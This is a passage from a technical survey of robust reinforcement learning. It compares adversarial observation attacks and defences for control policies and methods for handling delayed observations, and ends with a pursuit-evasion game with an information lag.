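A policy's worst-found return can drop when someone finds a stronger attack. Later in 2021, Sun and colleagues used their two-part attacker, PA-AD, against the same ATLA policies with memory and smoothing. They also used the same alternating method to train new policies against PA-AD, and called this PA-ATLA. The first two columns of returns below are for the same ATLA policies at the same budgets.

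| Task | ATLA, attacks of Zhang and colleagues | ATLA, with PA-AD added | PA-ATLA, lowest under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1772 | 1232 | 1529 |
| Walker2d | 3239 | 1224 | 2248 |
| Ant | 3765 | 220 | 2986 |
| HalfCheetah | 4806 | 2576 | 3840 |

On Ant, the policy lost 94 per cent of its published worst-case score. PA-AD also lowered the worst-found returns of plain PPO, to 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d and −2580 on Ant. Only on HalfCheetah did the older attacker remain stronger against plain PPO. The recovered shares therefore need recalculating with the new figures on both sides:

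| Task | ATLA, original estimate | ATLA, with PA-AD | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 45% | 36% | 46% |
| Walker2d | 64% | 11% | 39% |
| Ant | 71% | 34% | 67% |
| HalfCheetah | 70% | 42% | 58% |

PA-ATLA recovered between two fifths and two thirds of the loss, a clear advantage over the older method under these attacks. However, its weakest result shows the same overfitting. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA policy earned 2521 under PA-AD, the attack it trained against, but only 1529 under the older learned attacker. ATLA shows the reverse on Walker2d, earning 3663 under the older attacker and 1224 under PA-AD. Training against a mixture of both might help, but each policy in this comparison trained against only one.

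PA-ATLA also extends to images, where the older attacker does too little harm to be useful for training. In Pong, with each pixel's change limited to 0.0002, the older attacker left a DQN policy's score at 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21, the minimum. PA-AD gains its speed from access to the policy's network, which is available in training because the designer controls both the policy and the attacker.

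### Training without a separate attacker

ATLA uses half of its simulated steps to train the attacker. Algorithms such as SAC normally need fewer steps because they reuse stored experience, but this reuse works poorly with a learned attacker. The attacker's stored experience describes how an earlier version of the policy reacted to each perturbation, so it becomes outdated whenever the policy changes.

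Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the second learning process in a method called VALT. Whatever the policy loses, the attacker gains, so the policy's own value function also describes the attacker's prospects. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in the true state s, the attacker's value for showing ŝ is

−Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a)

Unlike the robust Sarsa attack, VALT trains Q on the assumption that the attack will continue at the next step.

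VALT also penalizes the attacker for departing from a uniformly random choice among the permitted observations. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight α, and there is no other regularization, the attacker shows each observation with a probability proportional to exp(−v/α), where v is the policy's resulting value. Suppose two false observations would leave the policy with values of 10 and 8. With α = 1, the attacker picks the more harmful one 7.4 times as often as the other, but with α = 10 only 1.2 times as often. Lowering α therefore moves training from nearly uniform noise towards the worst case.

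A different shortcut estimates the attacked return from ordinary, undisturbed play. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, call their method Advis. It starts from the same worst-case action probabilities as RADIAL-RL, lower for good actions and higher for bad ones. For every stretch of recorded play, it divides them by the original probabilities and multiplies the results into a weight:

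ρ = Πₜ π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the play, and π_wc gives the worst-case probabilities. Suppose two episodes earned 100 and 20, an average of 60. If an attack would make the good episode 0.1 times as likely and the bad one 1.5 times as likely, the weighted average is (0.1 × 100 + 1.5 × 20)/(0.1 + 1.5) = 25. The training objective is to raise this estimate or bring it closer to the natural return.

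Such weights become unusable over long episodes. If each action's probability falls by a fifth, the weight is 0.11 after ten steps but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after a hundred. Advis therefore uses short windows of play and increases the budget gradually. Reweighting also provides no evidence about behaviour that never occurred in training, so it cannot show the effect of an attack that makes a robot walk backwards if the robot has never done so.

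In timing tests on HalfCheetah with similar batch sizes, Advis took 1.4 times as long to train as plain PPO, while ATLA took 2.1 times and PA-ATLA 3.9 times as long.

### Attacks short of the worst case

An attacker that is too strong can ruin the training, because the policy learns nothing from a game that it always loses. If the only route to the goal crosses a narrow bridge and the attacker hides the policy's position there, no amount of practice will get it across. A much weaker attack would be harmless everywhere else. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation. For every state and action, the best possible response to the attack must still achieve at least

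Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst)

where Q_normal is the best value without an attack and Q_worst the best value under the strongest one. If these are 100 and 20, and α is 0.3, the attack must leave a value of at least 44 attainable.

The choice of α also determines when the policy should take a safer detour. If the attack uses its whole allowance, the detour is worthwhile when the points it gains under the strongest attack exceed α/(1 − α) times the points it loses in normal conditions. With α = 0.3, a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions must gain more than 4.3 points under the strongest attack. In large problems, a learned value function estimates how strong an attack each situation allows. In the reported experiments, intermediate values of α gave policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their performance in normal conditions. These policies did better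 than those trained against attacks of fixed or randomly drawn strength.

Real errors are often weaker than the worst case because they cannot change arbitrarily from one step to the next. In *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier methods mostly studied perturbations that are independent over time. A policy that learns to average such errors is still vulnerable to an error that drifts slowly in one direction. Their method, GRAD, treats the policy and the attacker as players in a zero-sum game with incomplete information and looks for an approximate equilibrium. At an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two cannot keep responding to each other endlessly as they do in the three-state example. They report that GRAD is more robust than earlier methods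 on continuous control tasks, whether or not successive errors are linked.

A policy trained for the worst case can also be needlessly cautious when the attacker is weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) argues that an attacker may first have to get past well-protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly it can interfere. Its method, PROTECTED, prepares a small set of policies and chooses among them during use based on how well they perform. The set contains only non-dominated policies, meaning that no alternative is at least as good against every attacker and better against some.

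The HalfCheetah results show why such a choice can help. Without an attack, plain PPO scores 7117 and ATLA with memory and smoothing scores 6157. Under the attacks of Zhang and colleagues, they score −660 and 4806. Compared with always using ATLA, a player that could switch would gain 960 points in each attack-free episode in which it used plain PPO, but lose 5466 in each attacked episode in which it did so. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if attacks are rare or the player recognizes them quickly. An attacker could also wait until the player has settled on plain PPO.

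### Reconstructing the true state

A system can also try to work out the true state before the policy acts, instead of learning actions that tolerate false readings. The belief-based version keeps all states that fit the readings and the error limit. Suppose an evader stands still at position 0 and the attacker can shift each reading by up to 10 centimetres. A reading of +10 means that the evader is between 0 and +20. If the next reading is −10, the evader must also be between −20 and 0, so only the true position fits both readings. But if the attacker keeps reporting +10, the range doesn't narrow, and the pursuer's best guess is the middle of the range, which is the false reading.

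Motion weakens the method further. An evader moving at 2.5 metres per second can travel 12.5 centimetres between readings taken 20 times a second. After readings of +10 and −10, the possible positions cover 12.5 centimetres instead of a single point. The pursuer can still choose the action with the best worst-case result across these positions, but training cannot remove the loss caused by the remaining uncertainty.

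For images, a diffusion model can do the reconstruction. It is trained on undisturbed play and replaces a received image with a similar one that the game could plausibly have produced. This removes speckled pixel noise, which never occurs in the real game, but protects less against the realistic false images of SHIFT.

Simple filters are meant to make the same correction without learning. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters in *RoAd-RL* under the same conditions on a moon-landing task and a motorway-driving task. Their benchmark contains 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence, but no policies trained against attacks and no learned attackers. The table's scores are all for SAC policies under a PGD attack. Each score is the average performance over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, relative to the policy's performance without an attack or a filter.

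| Filter | Moon landing | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Average of the last three readings | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Median of the last five readings | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| Clipping of outliers | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Replacement of suspicious readings | −0.63 | 0.17 |

Averaging recovered about 40 per cent of the loss in the landing task. In the driving task, where the attack did no damage, averaging cut performance almost in half. The policies had trained without filters, so even a harmless delay or distortion was outside their training. Clipping and replacement did far more harm than the attack in both tasks.

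Policies that the benchmark's attacks did not damage are not necessarily robust. The PPO driver scored 1.000 under every attack and every filter, which suggests that its actions hardly depended on its observations. Mohan and colleagues warn against treating the PPO results on the landing task as evidence of robustness, because that policy performed little better than a random one even before it was attacked.

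### Testing the defences again

Robustness is easy to overstate because learned attackers need careful tuning. Andam and colleagues trained policies with six defences and attacked each with PA-AD in 432 settings. The strongest 5 per cent of settings overlapped little between defences. A tester who tunes an attack on one defence and reuses the settings on another may therefore miss the second one's weaknesses.

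For their main comparison, Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. They rewrote all the methods in one software library and gave them the same network and 2 million training steps. The policies have no memory, and SA-PPO's smoothness penalty was not added to any of the other methods. Each cell gives the natural return, followed by the worst return found.

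| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| RADIAL-RL | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| ATLA | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4294 / 1934 | 3106 / 615 | 5781 / 1624 |
| Advis | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |

Advis has the highest worst-found return on every task, but its lead over RADIAL-RL on HalfCheetah is only 2 per cent, and it has the lowest natural return on Hopper. Andam and colleagues chose the defences' final settings based on results against the full set of attackers, so the worst-found returns are probably somewhat optimistic.

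ATLA without memory did worse than smoothing alone on all three tasks, as in Zhang and colleagues' results. It also did far worse than in its original test, where its lowest return under the attacks tested was 2170 on HalfCheetah and 2213 on Walker2d. The larger number of attackers may explain part of the drop, but ATLA also trained for 2 million steps instead of 5 million, in a newer version of the simulator. The study has no results for plain PPO under attack, so readers cannot calculate what share of the loss each method recovered.

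The ranking also depends on how much weight the strongest attackers receive. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-PPO when Andam and colleagues averaged over the strongest 1 or 2 per cent of attackers, but SA-PPO did better over larger shares, up to the strongest 10 per cent. This evidence favours Advis against a determined opponent with a copy of the policy, and may favour SA-PPO against less capable attackers.

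A bug in the original software adds to the uncertainty. Andam and colleagues found that when SA-PPO searches for the worst observation by gradient, its code makes the random nudge that starts the search far too small early in training. Later projects built on this code, including ATLA, contain the same bug. The published ATLA policies with memory and smoothing may therefore have been trained with a weaker smoothness penalty than intended, and a corrected version might recover more of the loss.

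## Late observations when there is no opponent

A policy that takes as input the age of its latest observation and the actions it has taken since then can often estimate the current state. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how predictable the environment is, so the same delay can have no effect on return in one task and halve it in another.

### Constant and random delay

Observations arrive one at a time and in order when the delay is a constant τ steps, but when the delay is random, none arrive on some steps and several arrive together on others. They can also arrive out of order. For example, if the states from steps 1, 2 and 3 are delayed by 2, 3 and 1 steps, the state from step 3 arrives at step 4, before the state from step 2, which arrives at step 5.

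Actions can also be late, when the motors carry out a command some steps after the policy chose it. Lee, Kim and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) that only the total delay matters for the decision. If the observation is two steps old and the command takes three steps to reach the motors, the command takes effect five steps after the state on which the policy based it. The same happens when the observation is five steps old and the command is executed immediately. In both cases the policy has the same information, because it chose all the actions in between and so knows them.

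Random delays weaken this equivalence. A time stamp shows how old an observation is when it arrives, but the policy must choose an action before the delay in carrying it out can be known. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) therefore combines sensing, computing and transmission times into one round-trip delay, which is unknown when the policy chooses an action.

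### Adding recent actions to the state

For a constant delay, the standard remedy is to give the policy a longer input, the augmented state:

xₜ = (sₜ₋τ, aₜ₋τ, …, aₜ₋₁)

The augmented state contains the last state the policy has seen, sₜ₋τ, and the τ actions it has chosen since. At the next step a new state arrives, with probabilities that depend only on sₜ₋τ and the oldest stored action, aₜ₋τ. That action is then dropped and the newest one is added. The next augmented state therefore depends only on the current one and the current action, which restores the Markov property. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed in 2003 that an optimal policy for this enlarged process is also optimal for the delayed problem. The reward has to arrive as late as the state, because an immediate reward could give the policy information about the current state.

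Adding past actions to the state makes the problem much larger. With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of τ steps, there are |S| × |A|^τ augmented states. In a game with 54 possible actions and a delay of six steps, each original state becomes 54⁶, or about 25 billion, augmented states. In tasks with continuous actions, the input grows instead. On Humanoid, where each action consists of 17 numbers, a delay of 20 steps adds 340 numbers to the policy's input, and the policy has to learn how they matter.

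A recurrent network that also receives the previous action at each step can replace the fixed list of actions. According to Alves Neto, this avoids choosing a history length in advance, but training needs more memory and computation, and long delays make it harder to trace a reward back to the action that led to it.

### Why a deterministic world loses nothing

If the world is deterministic and the policy knows its dynamics, a delay of any length leaves the best return unchanged, so the irreducible loss is zero. The policy starts from sₜ₋τ and calculates the effect of each of its τ remembered actions in order. This gives it the exact current state, so it can act as an exact-state policy would. Wikman and colleagues point out that this applies to the usual walking benchmarks, whose physics is deterministic.

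The start of an episode is a small exception. The MuJoCo tasks begin from a slightly random position, so a policy has to act for the first τ steps without having observed that position.

For the robot whose state is a single number, the exact-state policy pushes back with 1.1 times the reading. If the reading is one step late, this policy pushes against a deviation that its previous push has already removed. The robot swings from side to side, and the swings grow by about 5 per cent a step. A policy that stores its last push can calculate the current deviation and remove it at once, so all of the loss can be avoided.

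A policy without memory can only respond to the delay by pushing more gently. With a delay of one step, a push of about 0.3 times the reading brings the robot back, though more slowly. Once the delay reaches ten steps, no push proportional to the latest reading can stabilize the robot. A policy that remembers its pushes still has no loss, except at the start.

### What delay costs when the world is random

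Wikman and colleagues show with a coin-flipping game that the result fails in random environments. The game flips a fair coin at every step, and the player earns 1 for naming the face that is up. A player who sees the coin is always right. With a delay of one step, the player sees only the previous flip, which reveals nothing about the current one, so no strategy can be right more than half the time on average. The delay therefore causes an irreducible loss of half the best attainable return.

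When a fair coin is flipped at every step, an observation even one step old is useless, so longer delays do no further harm. In most environments, observations lose their value more gradually. Suppose the coin keeps its face with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise turns over. The best guess of its current face is then right 90 per cent of the time with a delay of one step, 82 per cent with two and 63 per cent with six.

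In an unstable system, the loss keeps growing as the delay gets longer. If a random push with variance σ² also hits the one-number robot at every step, even a policy with exact, current readings averages a reward of −σ² per step, because the next push is unpredictable. With a delay, the policy also can't observe the most recent pushes, and the effect of each one grows by 10 per cent a step before the policy can respond. This adds an unavoidable loss of 1.2σ² per step for a delay of one step, 9.2σ² for five and 33σ² for ten.

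### Learning the values of undelayed states

Belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL), which Jangwon Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids part of the growth in the number of states. It builds on SAC, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that follows an action. Only the actor has to work with late observations, because the critic has no role once training ends. BPQL uses this as follows:

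1. The actor receives the augmented state xₜ and chooses an action aₜ.
2. After τ more steps, the true state sₜ arrives. The program stores it together with xₜ, the action and the reward.
3. The critic learns the value Q(sₜ, aₜ) from these records, so it only has to cover ordinary states.
4. The actor learns to choose actions for xₜ that have a high value in the recorded state sₜ.

In the records, similar augmented states are paired with different true states, so the actor learns actions that do well on average across the possible current states, weighted by their probability. The method is approximate because the future return also depends on remembered actions, which the critic does not receive.

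Wikman and colleagues trained BPQL for one million steps at several constant delays, with and without noise in the robot's actions. Noise of 5 per cent means a random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the action's full range, so the same chosen action in the same state can have different results. The table gives the best average return each policy reached in regular tests during training.

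| Delay in steps | HalfCheetah, no noise | HalfCheetah, 5% | HalfCheetah, 20% | Humanoid, no noise | Humanoid, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8159 | 7121 | 4929 | 5266 | 5292 |
| 6 | 6027 | 5400 | 3192 | 5417 | 5462 |
| 9 | 5778 | 5011 | 2903 | 5483 | 5385 |
| 15 | 5862 | 4993 | 1907 | 5384 | 5457 |
| 18 | 5730 | 4989 | 2042 | 5207 | 1692 |
| 21 | 5774 | 4779 | 1776 | 4837 | 2200 |
| 24 | 3903 | 4517 | 1301 | 3639 | 740 |

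Without noise, HalfCheetah's return fell by only 4 per cent when the delay rose from 6 to 21 steps. The same increase in delay reduced the return by 12 per cent with 5 per cent noise and by 44 per cent with 20 per cent noise. This is what one would expect if noise made part of the loss unavoidable. But the drop between 3 and 6 steps without noise must come from a failure of training, since a perfect policy would lose almost nothing there.

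Humanoid's sudden collapse between delays of 15 and 18 steps, with 2.5 per cent noise, also looks more like failed training than missing information, because information should be lost gradually as the delay grows. Some of the irregularities are probably due to chance. At a delay of 24 steps, for example, HalfCheetah did better with 5 per cent noise than with none. Wikman and colleagues believe that averaging over more test episodes and several trained policies would remove such outliers.

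Deterministic benchmarks overstate how well delay methods work, because a method only has to identify the true state. It never has to choose an action that suits several possible states, so a method that cannot do this may score as well as one that can. A high score is also weak evidence of performance on tasks where part of the loss is unavoidable. Wikman and colleagues conclude that tests of delay methods should use random dynamics, and added 5 per cent noise in their main comparison.

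### Prediction, imitation and merging

Another approach uses a learned model to apply the reasoning from the deterministic case. A network first learns to predict the next state from a state and an action. During play, the program starts from the last observed state, feeds in the actions taken since then one by one, and passes the final prediction to an ordinary policy. Delayed SAC works this way. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so small errors build up over a long delay. A single predicted state can also mislead the policy when the environment is random. If an evader is equally likely to have gone left or right, the average prediction puts it in the middle, even though it is on one side or the other.

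A belief assigns a probability to each possible current state. DFBT, which Qingyuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns from recorded play to forecast this belief without chaining one-step predictions.

Imitation methods first train an expert on the exact, current state, usually in simulation. They then train the delayed policy to choose, from its augmented state, the action the expert would take in the true state. DIDA (2022) and VDPO (2024) are examples. Copying is easier than learning from rewards because the expert supplies a correct action for every step. A perfect copy would lose nothing in a deterministic environment, but when transitions are random, the same augmented state can correspond to several true states. If the expert would turn left in one and right in another, a policy that copies the average drives straight on. The approach also needs a version of the task without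 delay, which may not be available for a physical robot.

*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) reduces the number of augmented states by merging those that imply the same belief about the current state. On a grid, for example, stepping left and then up leads to the same square as stepping up and then left, so the policy need not distinguish the two histories. In a deterministic world, the merged problem has no more states than the game without delay, so the bound on how much experience a learner needs no longer grows with the delay. In a random world, two histories rarely lead to exactly the same belief, so the method merges those with nearly the same belief, at some loss. Merging does not recover information that is missing because of the delay.

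The practical algorithm for robots, D²HPG, skips the search for equivalent histories and treats the undelayed task as the merged one. Once the late states arrive, it matches each action with the state in which the action took effect and trains an undelayed policy on these records. It then trains the delayed policy with BPQL while also pulling it towards the average and spread of the undelayed policy's actions. The next table compares the methods at delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Naive SAC treats the late state as the current one throughout training, and augmented SAC learns from the augmented state with no other method for handling the delay.

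| Method | HalfCheetah, 5 | HalfCheetah, 10 | HalfCheetah, 20 | Walker2d, 5 | Walker2d, 10 | Walker2d, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive SAC | −276 | −281 | −262 | 45 | 59 | 55 |
| Delayed SAC | 1753 | 555 | 553 | 859 | 208 | 103 |
| Augmented SAC | 2131 | 946 | 111 | 1265 | 1336 | 347 |
| VDPO | 4820 | 3329 | 2342 | 3403 | 2588 | 795 |
| BPQL | 5216 | 4267 | 2861 | 2477 | 2332 | 847 |
| D²HPG | 5226 | 4551 | 4089 | 2705 | 2388 | 1152 |

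Without delay, SAC's return was 8608 on HalfCheetah and 3306 on Walker2d. All these returns are averages over all of training, so slow learning lowers them even if the final policy is good. They are not comparable with the best returns that Wikman and colleagues report.

Naive SAC learned almost nothing on HalfCheetah, where a random policy earns −285. With a delay of 20 steps, D²HPG, the best method in the table, recovered 49 per cent of the difference between naive SAC and SAC without delay, while BPQL recovered 35 per cent. These tasks had no action noise, so the remaining loss could also have been removed, except in the first 20 steps of each episode.

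On Ant, VDPO reached a return of 4373 with a delay of five steps, while SAC reached only 3279 without delay. A delay cannot raise the best attainable return, so SAC must have been well short of it, and its undelayed return is not an upper limit for methods that handle delay.

The reason for using the undelayed task as the merged one holds only for deterministic dynamics, so Lee and colleagues tested D²HPG with action noise at a delay of ten steps. At their highest noise level, which equals 5 per cent on Wikman and colleagues' scale, D²HPG kept between 65 and 84 per cent of its noise-free return on five tasks, and BPQL kept between 69 and 89 per cent. D²HPG kept a larger share than BPQL on Ant and Walker2d and a smaller share on the other three. They did not compare these results with an undelayed policy under the same noise, so it is unclear how much of the loss the noise would have caused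 without the delay.

### Waiting for the longest delay

Lee and colleagues (2025) propose a "conservative agent" that turns a random delay with a known maximum into a constant one. The agent holds back each observation until its age equals the maximum delay. If the maximum is ten steps, the policy always acts on the state from ten steps ago, even if newer ones have arrived. The observations are then back in order, and any method for constant delays works unchanged.

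BPQL with this conservative rule achieved returns of 5584, 4810 and 3727 on HalfCheetah when delays varied uniformly up to 5, 10 and 20 steps. DCAC, a method designed for random delays, achieved 2562, 1825 and 861. Lee and colleagues describe the rule's results as nearly identical to BPQL's results when the delay is always at the maximum. On HalfCheetah, however, the constant-delay returns were lower, at 5213, 4282 and 3063. The two problems should be equivalent, so differences of this size suggest that five training runs per setting leave considerable uncertainty.

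They also say that the conversion sacrifices no performance. This is true compared with a constant delay at the maximum, but a policy that used each observation as soon as it arrived might do better. Waiting discards information if the environment is random, though in principle it does no harm in a deterministic one. For the one-number robot with random pushes, acting on a reading from ten steps ago when one from five steps ago is available raises the irreducible loss from 9.2σ² to 33σ² per step.

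### Preparing an action for every possible delay

Wikman and colleagues designed their method, Actor-Critic with Delay Adaptation (ACDA), to avoid this waste. The policy may run on a distant computer, while a small buffer on the robot keeps the time and passes actions to the motors. The policy does not know when its message will reach the buffer, so it prepares for every possibility:

1. The robot sends its current state, a time stamp and the contents of its buffer.
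2. For each possible delay of k steps, the program works out which actions the robot will probably have carried out before the reply arrives. It assumes that the previous messages also took k steps.
3. A learned model turns the state and these actions into a summary of the probable states k steps later.
4. The policy chooses an action for that situation, followed by several reserve actions in case no newer message arrives in time.
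5. The program sends all these rows of actions together. The buffer measures the actual delay and uses the matching row.

For example, if a reply to the state of step 17 arrives at step 20, the buffer carries out the first action of the third row. If nothing newer arrives at steps 21 and 22, it continues with the second and third actions of that row. The buffer discards messages that arrive after a newer one. The assumption in the second step works well when the delay changes slowly but fails briefly when it jumps.

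One test used bursts of delay: the delay was normally one or two steps, but about once every 125 steps it jumped to between 22 and 24 and stayed there for 20 steps on average. A second test replayed 100,000 delays that Wikman and colleagues had recorded on the Wi-Fi network of a busy library. Half of these delays were a single step, and 99 per cent were at most 16 steps. BPQL and VDPO waited for 24 steps in the first test and 16 in the second. All returns were measured with 5 per cent action noise.

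| Method | HalfCheetah, bursts | Walker2d, bursts | HalfCheetah, Wi-Fi | Walker2d, Wi-Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring delay | 2064 | 708 | 3325 | 514 |
| VDPO | 3144 | 847 | 4159 | 2696 |
| BPQL | 4320 | 1216 | 3209 | 995 |
| ACDA | 5984 | 3864 | 8369 | 4425 |

ACDA came first in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and delay in the main comparison, partly because its competitors used cautiously long waiting times. When Wikman and colleagues also tried shorter waiting times and counted each competitor's best result, ACDA came first in 15 of 25 combinations.

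The Wi-Fi test is also harsher than the real network. One step in the recording lasts 8 milliseconds, so a 16-step delay was about an eighth of a second. A HalfCheetah step lasts 50 milliseconds, so the same 16 steps delayed the simulated robot's observations by 0.8 seconds. The real delay would have been about three HalfCheetah steps.

On Hopper under the burst delays, action noise reversed the ranking of the three methods. Without noise, VDPO scored 3478, BPQL 3176 and ACDA 2382. With 5 per cent noise, VDPO scored 709, BPQL 1329 and ACDA 2095. This is consistent with the argument that waiting is harmless only in a deterministic environment. The comparison without noise also favours VDPO because its software starts every test episode from the same position, so its score reflects a single repeated episode.

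### Updating a belief when old observations arrive

When each observation contains the full state, a policy can ignore an old one that arrives after a newer one, but a late camera image may show something that the newer image misses. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the policy must know whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. If one digit is missing, the policy's belief is 50–50. When the digit arrives, the policy has to go back to the other digits to correct this belief, because the belief no longer contains what they were.

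The method, DA-Dreamer, does this with DreamerV3's learned world model. It stores all observations since the earliest one still missing and reprocesses those time steps in order whenever a new observation arrives. The model updates its internal state with each available observation and predicts the change from the action alone when one is missing. The policy then acts on the resulting state. The model can train on complete sequences because the program stores each episode only after all its observations have arrived.

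On HalfCheetah with delays of 0 to 10 steps, DA-Dreamer scored 4985, ahead of DCAC (3841) and an earlier method by Wang and colleagues (4189). With delays of up to 20 steps, it scored 2959, well below the 4243 of Wang and colleagues' method. DA-Dreamer's advantage was greater on tasks in which a simulated robot arm works from camera images. One such task was pressing a button in episodes of only 50 steps. With delays of about 20 steps, DA-Dreamer succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a policy that treated the latest image as current. With delays of at most five steps, the simpler policy did at least as well, succeeding 99 per cent of the time compared with DA-Dreamer's 90 per cent.

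Karamzade and colleagues also trained DA-Dreamer without delay and added the belief updates only when they tested it with delays of 0 to 10 steps. On HalfCheetah its return was 2642, about half its return when trained with delay. On Humanoid it was 1809, almost the same as the 1854 from training with delay. A policy trained on current observations can therefore cope with some delays if a good model updates its input, but on some tasks it also has to learn to act on an uncertain belief.

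### Correcting only the training signal

All the methods so far give the policy more than the latest observation. López and Cruz (2026), in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, test how well a policy can do with that observation alone. Their actor receives only the late state sₜ₋τ and has no memory. The critic also receives the true state sₜ, which the program fills in after the episode from the observation that arrived τ steps later. Their method, like BPQL, is a special case of training a critic on information that the policy will not have when deployed.

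López and Cruz trained each method at delays from 0 to 16 steps, with 20 runs per setting. They score each method by the area under a curve fitted to its returns across the delays. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the best episode of any method at every delay.

| Task | SAC | SAC with hindsight critics | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
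| Swimmer | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Reacher | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Hindsight critics improved on SAC in six of the eight tasks tested, but in two of those six, both pole-balancing tasks, the gain was less than 0.01. On Walker2d and Hopper, the scores stayed close to a random policy's, and plain PPO did better. At a delay of 16 steps, the method struggled to learn at all.

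The one-number robot suggests why a better critic can only help so much. With a delay of ten steps or more, no proportional response to the latest reading keeps that robot stable, however accurately the critic judges the response. A policy needs its own recent actions to work out what has happened since that reading. When López and Cruz added these actions to the policy's input, all the methods they compared scored higher, and the version with hindsight critics scored highest on five of the eight tasks.

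## Late observations against an opponent

A policy with a record of its own recent actions can often infer what has happened since its latest observation. Against an opponent, the current state also depends on what the other player has done in that time. A good opponent makes some of its choices at random, so even a complete record of its earlier behaviour doesn't reveal its latest actions. The policy therefore has to guess the current state, even when the rules of the game are deterministic.

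### A ship that dodges a bomb

Rufus Isaacs and Lester Dubins studied the simplest game of this kind in the 1950s. Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* describes a version in which a ship on a long row of cells has to move one cell left or right at every step. A bomber sees the ship's position at every step, but its only bomb takes two steps to fall. The bomber may wait as long as it likes before dropping the bomb, and the ship doesn't notice the drop.

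With no lag, the bomber always hits. With a lag of one step, the ship can be in either of two cells. If the ship tosses a fair coin for each move, no shot hits with probability above 1/2. The bomber can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two cells, so the value of the game is 1/2.

With a lag of two, the ship ends up two cells to the left, two cells to the right or back where it was. Fair coins no longer serve it well. Two of the four possible pairs of moves lead back to the starting cell, so a bomber that aims there still hits half the time. The ship does better if it tends to keep its direction. Let x be the probability that it repeats its last move:

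| Where the ship ends up | Its two moves | Probability | With x = 0.618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells ahead | Keep, keep | x² | 0.382 |
| The same cell | Keep, turn or turn, turn | 1 − x | 0.382 |
| Two cells behind | Turn, keep | x(1 − x) | 0.236 |

As x increases, the bomber becomes more likely to hit the ship by aiming at the first cell and less likely to hit it by aiming at the second. The ship is safest when these two probabilities are equal, at x² = 1 − x, which gives x = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The bomber then hits with a probability of at most (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382.

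### Why the ship cannot do better

A more complicated rule, even one that depends on the whole history of moves, offers no more protection. To see why, suppose that under some rule every shot, whenever it is fired, hits with probability at most p, where p is less than 1/2. Let M be the highest probability with which the ship ever makes a particular move.

1. A shot at the middle cell misses only if the ship makes two equal moves, so these must have a probability of at least 1 − p. The second move repeats the first with a probability of at most M. Therefore M is at least 1 − p.
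2. Take a moment when the ship moves right with probability M, or as close to M as it ever gets. A shot at the right-hand cell and a shot at the middle cell each hit with a probability of at most p, which leaves at least 1 − 2p for two moves to the left. But that probability is at most (1 − M)M.
3. Because M is at least 1 − p, which is more than 1/2, the product M(1 − M) is at most p(1 − p). It follows that p(1 − p) ≥ 1 − 2p, or p² − 3p + 1 ≤ 0, and the smallest p that satisfies this is 0.382.

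So whatever rule the ship follows, the bomber has a shot that hits with probability 0.382, or as close to that as one likes. But the bomber doesn't know the rule, and the right moment to fire might come only rarely. *Pursuit-Evasion Games with Incomplete Information in Discrete Time* (Gurel-Gurevich, 2018) proves that games in which one side collects bounded, non-negative payoffs have a value even when the players see only part of what happens. The side that wants to keep the payoff low has an optimal strategy, and the other side can guarantee an amount as close to the value as it likes. The bomber game meets these conditions if a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0, so the bomber can guarantee a hit probability as close to 0.382 as it likes without knowing the ship's rule.

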